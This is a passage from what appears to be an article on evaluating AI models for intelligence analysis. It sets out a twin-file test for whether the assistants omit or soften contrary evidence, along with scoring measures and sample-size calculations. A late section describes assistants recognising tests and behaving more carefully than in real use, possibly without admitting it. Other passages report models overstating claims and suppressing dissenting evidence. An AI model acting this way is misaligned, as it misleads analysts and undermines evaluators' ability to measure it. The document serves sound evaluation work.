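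ICD 203 requires agencies to review their products against these standards regularly. But if a finished product mentions no contrary information, a reviewer who sees only that product can't tell whether none existed or the assistant omitted it. The directive also doesn't define "significant", but test designers can define it by setting a minimum likelihood ratio.

ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. How to check a language model against ICD 203's standards is still an open question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a short research proposal from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, poses this question but suggests no method. It raises concerns about invented sources and about identical requests that produce different answers, but does not mention real sources that the model leaves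 out. Pfaff's article for the CIA (2026) comes closer to that problem, warning that AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, contrary to standards that value dissent.

### A test with twin files

An experimenter could test an assistant for suppression in seven steps.

1. Write case files with known answers. Each file has two hypotheses and about 20 short reports, and the writer decides in advance which hypothesis is true. Two experts estimate the likelihood ratio of every report.
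2. Put one strong contrary item in each file, at a random position. The other reports are weak and, taken together, favour the wrong hypothesis.
3. Make a twin of each file in which an item of equal strength, length and position supports the hypothesis that the weak reports favour.
4. Add a harmless oddity to both files, such as a misspelt name in the night guard's logbook.
5. Fix the length of the output, at 150 words for example.
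6. Run each file twice, once with a neutral request and once with a sentence such as "I think it was the wiring".
7. Ask for three kinds of output: a free summary, a summary with a plain request for evidence against the leading explanation, and a competing-hypotheses matrix.

The main result is the differential omission rate for each combination of steps 6 and 7. Existing tests, such as HypoArena, don't supply it.

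The experts in step 1 need written rules. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models that graded the importance of facts without such rules agreed little more than chance would predict (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair with a written rubric reached 0.66. The contrary item should also appear only once in the file. About a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed.

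The twin is the hardest part to get right. A laboratory report that rules petrol out would be weaker evidence than one that finds it. With the rates assumed earlier (petrol in 80% of samples after arson and 4% after an electrical fault), finding petrol favours arson by 20 to 1, while its absence favours an electrical fault by only 4.8 to 1. An assistant could then have a good reason to keep the contrary report more often than the twin.

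A better twin keeps the petrol report word for word and replaces the weak reports with ones that favour arson, such as a dispute with a former tenant. The petrol report is then contrary evidence in one file and supporting evidence in the other. When the user states a view, one file is enough, because the petrol report is contrary evidence if the user says "I think it was the wiring" and supporting evidence if the user says "I think it was arson".

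A differential omission rate of zero would rule out suppression on these files, but when space is limited, a good assistant should omit the contrary item less often than the matching supporting item, because the contrary item changes the probability more. In the original file, the petrol report cuts the probability of an electrical fault from 84% to 21%. In a twin file, an item that favours the electrical fault by 20 to 1 raises that probability only from 84% to 99%.

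The length limit needs a trial run, because a difference is hard to detect if the limit is so generous that every item survives or so tight that hardly any do. A limit at which the assistant omits about a fifth of the supporting items leaves room to detect a difference in either direction. The matrix should have the same limit as the summaries, or it might keep more evidence only because it has more space.

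### Scoring the outputs

| Measure | What the scorer records |
|---|---|
| Survival | Whether the output states the strong item |
| Softening | Whether the item keeps its original certainty and detail |
| Placement | Whether the matrix marks it against the right hypothesis, and how strongly |
| Reader's judgment | The probability that a person gives after reading only the output |
| False alarms | Whether the output presents the harmless oddity as evidence |

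Scoring survival is easy because the experimenter knows what to look for. The scorer answers a closed question, such as whether the laboratory's finding of petrol appears in the output. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that models handle such questions much better than the open question "is anything missing?" The scorer should not know whether the item was contrary or supporting in that run, and people should check a sample of the scores.

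Tests need separate scores for whether contrary evidence survives and whether it is softened. In their study of Swiss court decisions, Cho and colleagues told the grading model to mark a fact as not included if it was missing, vague or changed in legal meaning. This rule is sensible for an overall measure, but it can't show which of these problems occurred.

A published scale offers a starting point for measuring how much an assistant softens contrary evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines whether conclusions in research reports sound firmer than the cited documents justify. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches them for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5.

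A score of 3 or more means a material overstatement. Depending on the question set, 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna scored that high, as did 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The method can't detect contrary evidence in documents that the report doesn't cite. An experimenter with twin files could score the strong item alone on a similar five-point scale and compare its average score when it is contrary with its average when it is supporting.

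An item of evidence can survive in a matrix but carry the wrong mark, so the scorer should also compare the marks with the experts' likelihood ratios.

The reader's judgment matters most, because it shows whether losing contrary evidence changes anyone's mind. Some people would read the assistant's output and others the full file, and each would estimate the probability of both hypotheses. Nobody should see two versions of the same case. If readers of the full warehouse file average 25% for an electrical fault and readers of the summary average 70%, the summary has misled its readers, even if it mentions the petrol.

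Counting false alarms prevents an assistant from scoring well by flagging everything, as Qwen2.5-72B tended to do with the answer keys. Some files should therefore contain no strong contrary item. When the user asks for evidence against the leading explanation of such a file, the assistant should answer that the reports contain nothing strong against it.

That answer is right only if the assistant has seen everything relevant. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for this. If a title is missing from a conference's complete index, no such paper appeared there, but a paper missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search may still have appeared. Models from three families often treated partial records as complete, and changing the prompt tended to replace these errors with excessive caution. A few test files should therefore state that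 the assistant has only some of the reports. In those files, a flat statement that "there is no evidence of arson" would count as an error.

### How many files the test needs

Suppose an assistant omits 30% of contrary items and 20% of matched supporting ones. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) with a two-sided 5% significance level. The number of files needed in each arm is:

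n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The test needs about 290 files with a contrary item and 290 with a supporting one. With only 30 of each, it would detect the difference about 15% of the time. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is even-handed.

Two kinds of request and three kinds of output make six combinations and 3,480 outputs in total. A model could judge all of them, but that is too many for human readers, who could judge a random sample.

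The formula treats the two arms as unrelated. Using twins should require fewer files, because the assistant is likely to omit both items when a case is hard to summarize. If it omits both items in 15% of pairs, only the contrary one in another 15%, and only the supporting one in 5%, about 155 pairs are enough. The experimenter won't know these shares beforehand, so planning for 290 pairs is safer.

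Other questions need more files. Distinguishing a rate of 25% from one of 20% takes about 1,090 files per arm. Showing that a user's stated view causes the suppression takes about 540 files in each of the four groups if the gap is 10 points with the stated view and zero without it, because the test compares two uncertain gaps.

These numbers apply only if the files are independent, and ten versions of the warehouse fire with different names are not. Running one file ten times shows how consistent the assistant is but adds little information about other files. If each case supplies ten files whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction raises 290 to about 550.

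### Recognized tests and famous cases

An assistant may detect that it is being tested, because a neat set of weak clues with one startling laboratory result looks more like a puzzle than the material an analyst usually receives. It might then handle the evidence more carefully than it would in real use, which would make the measured survival rate too high.

Messier test files would be harder for the model to recognize as tests. They could contain anything from zero to three strong contrary items, along with duplicates, irrelevant attachments and requests copied from real users. An agency could also slip some test files into the assistant's ordinary workload and compare the results. The experimenter can ask the model afterwards whether a file seemed artificial, although a model might recognize a test without admitting it. If contrary evidence survives more often in the files it suspected,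 the model may be treating that evidence differently when it thinks it is being tested.

Famous cases cause a different problem, because the model may already know the answer. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes has a known answer and well-documented contrary evidence, both useful in a test, but a model has probably read that the tubes were for rockets. It might keep the Department of Energy's dissent because it knows the department was right, and it would not have that knowledge in a current dispute. Memory can also override the evidence, as it did when Zhang and Li's agents gave the textbook answer after the researchers had reversed the data.

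Changing the names may not disguise a case well enough, since an order for 60,000 aluminium tubes 81 mm across would identify the Iraq dispute by itself. Inventing the cases is safer. Before using a case, the experimenter can show the model only the opening paragraph and ask what happened next. If the model supplies correct details that the paragraph doesn't contain, the case is too familiar.

Invented cases can also become familiar to later models that train on them after publication. An agency comparing each new assistant with the last therefore needs a reserve of unpublished cases. If the assistant runs on an outside company's computers, the agency should use each case only a few times.
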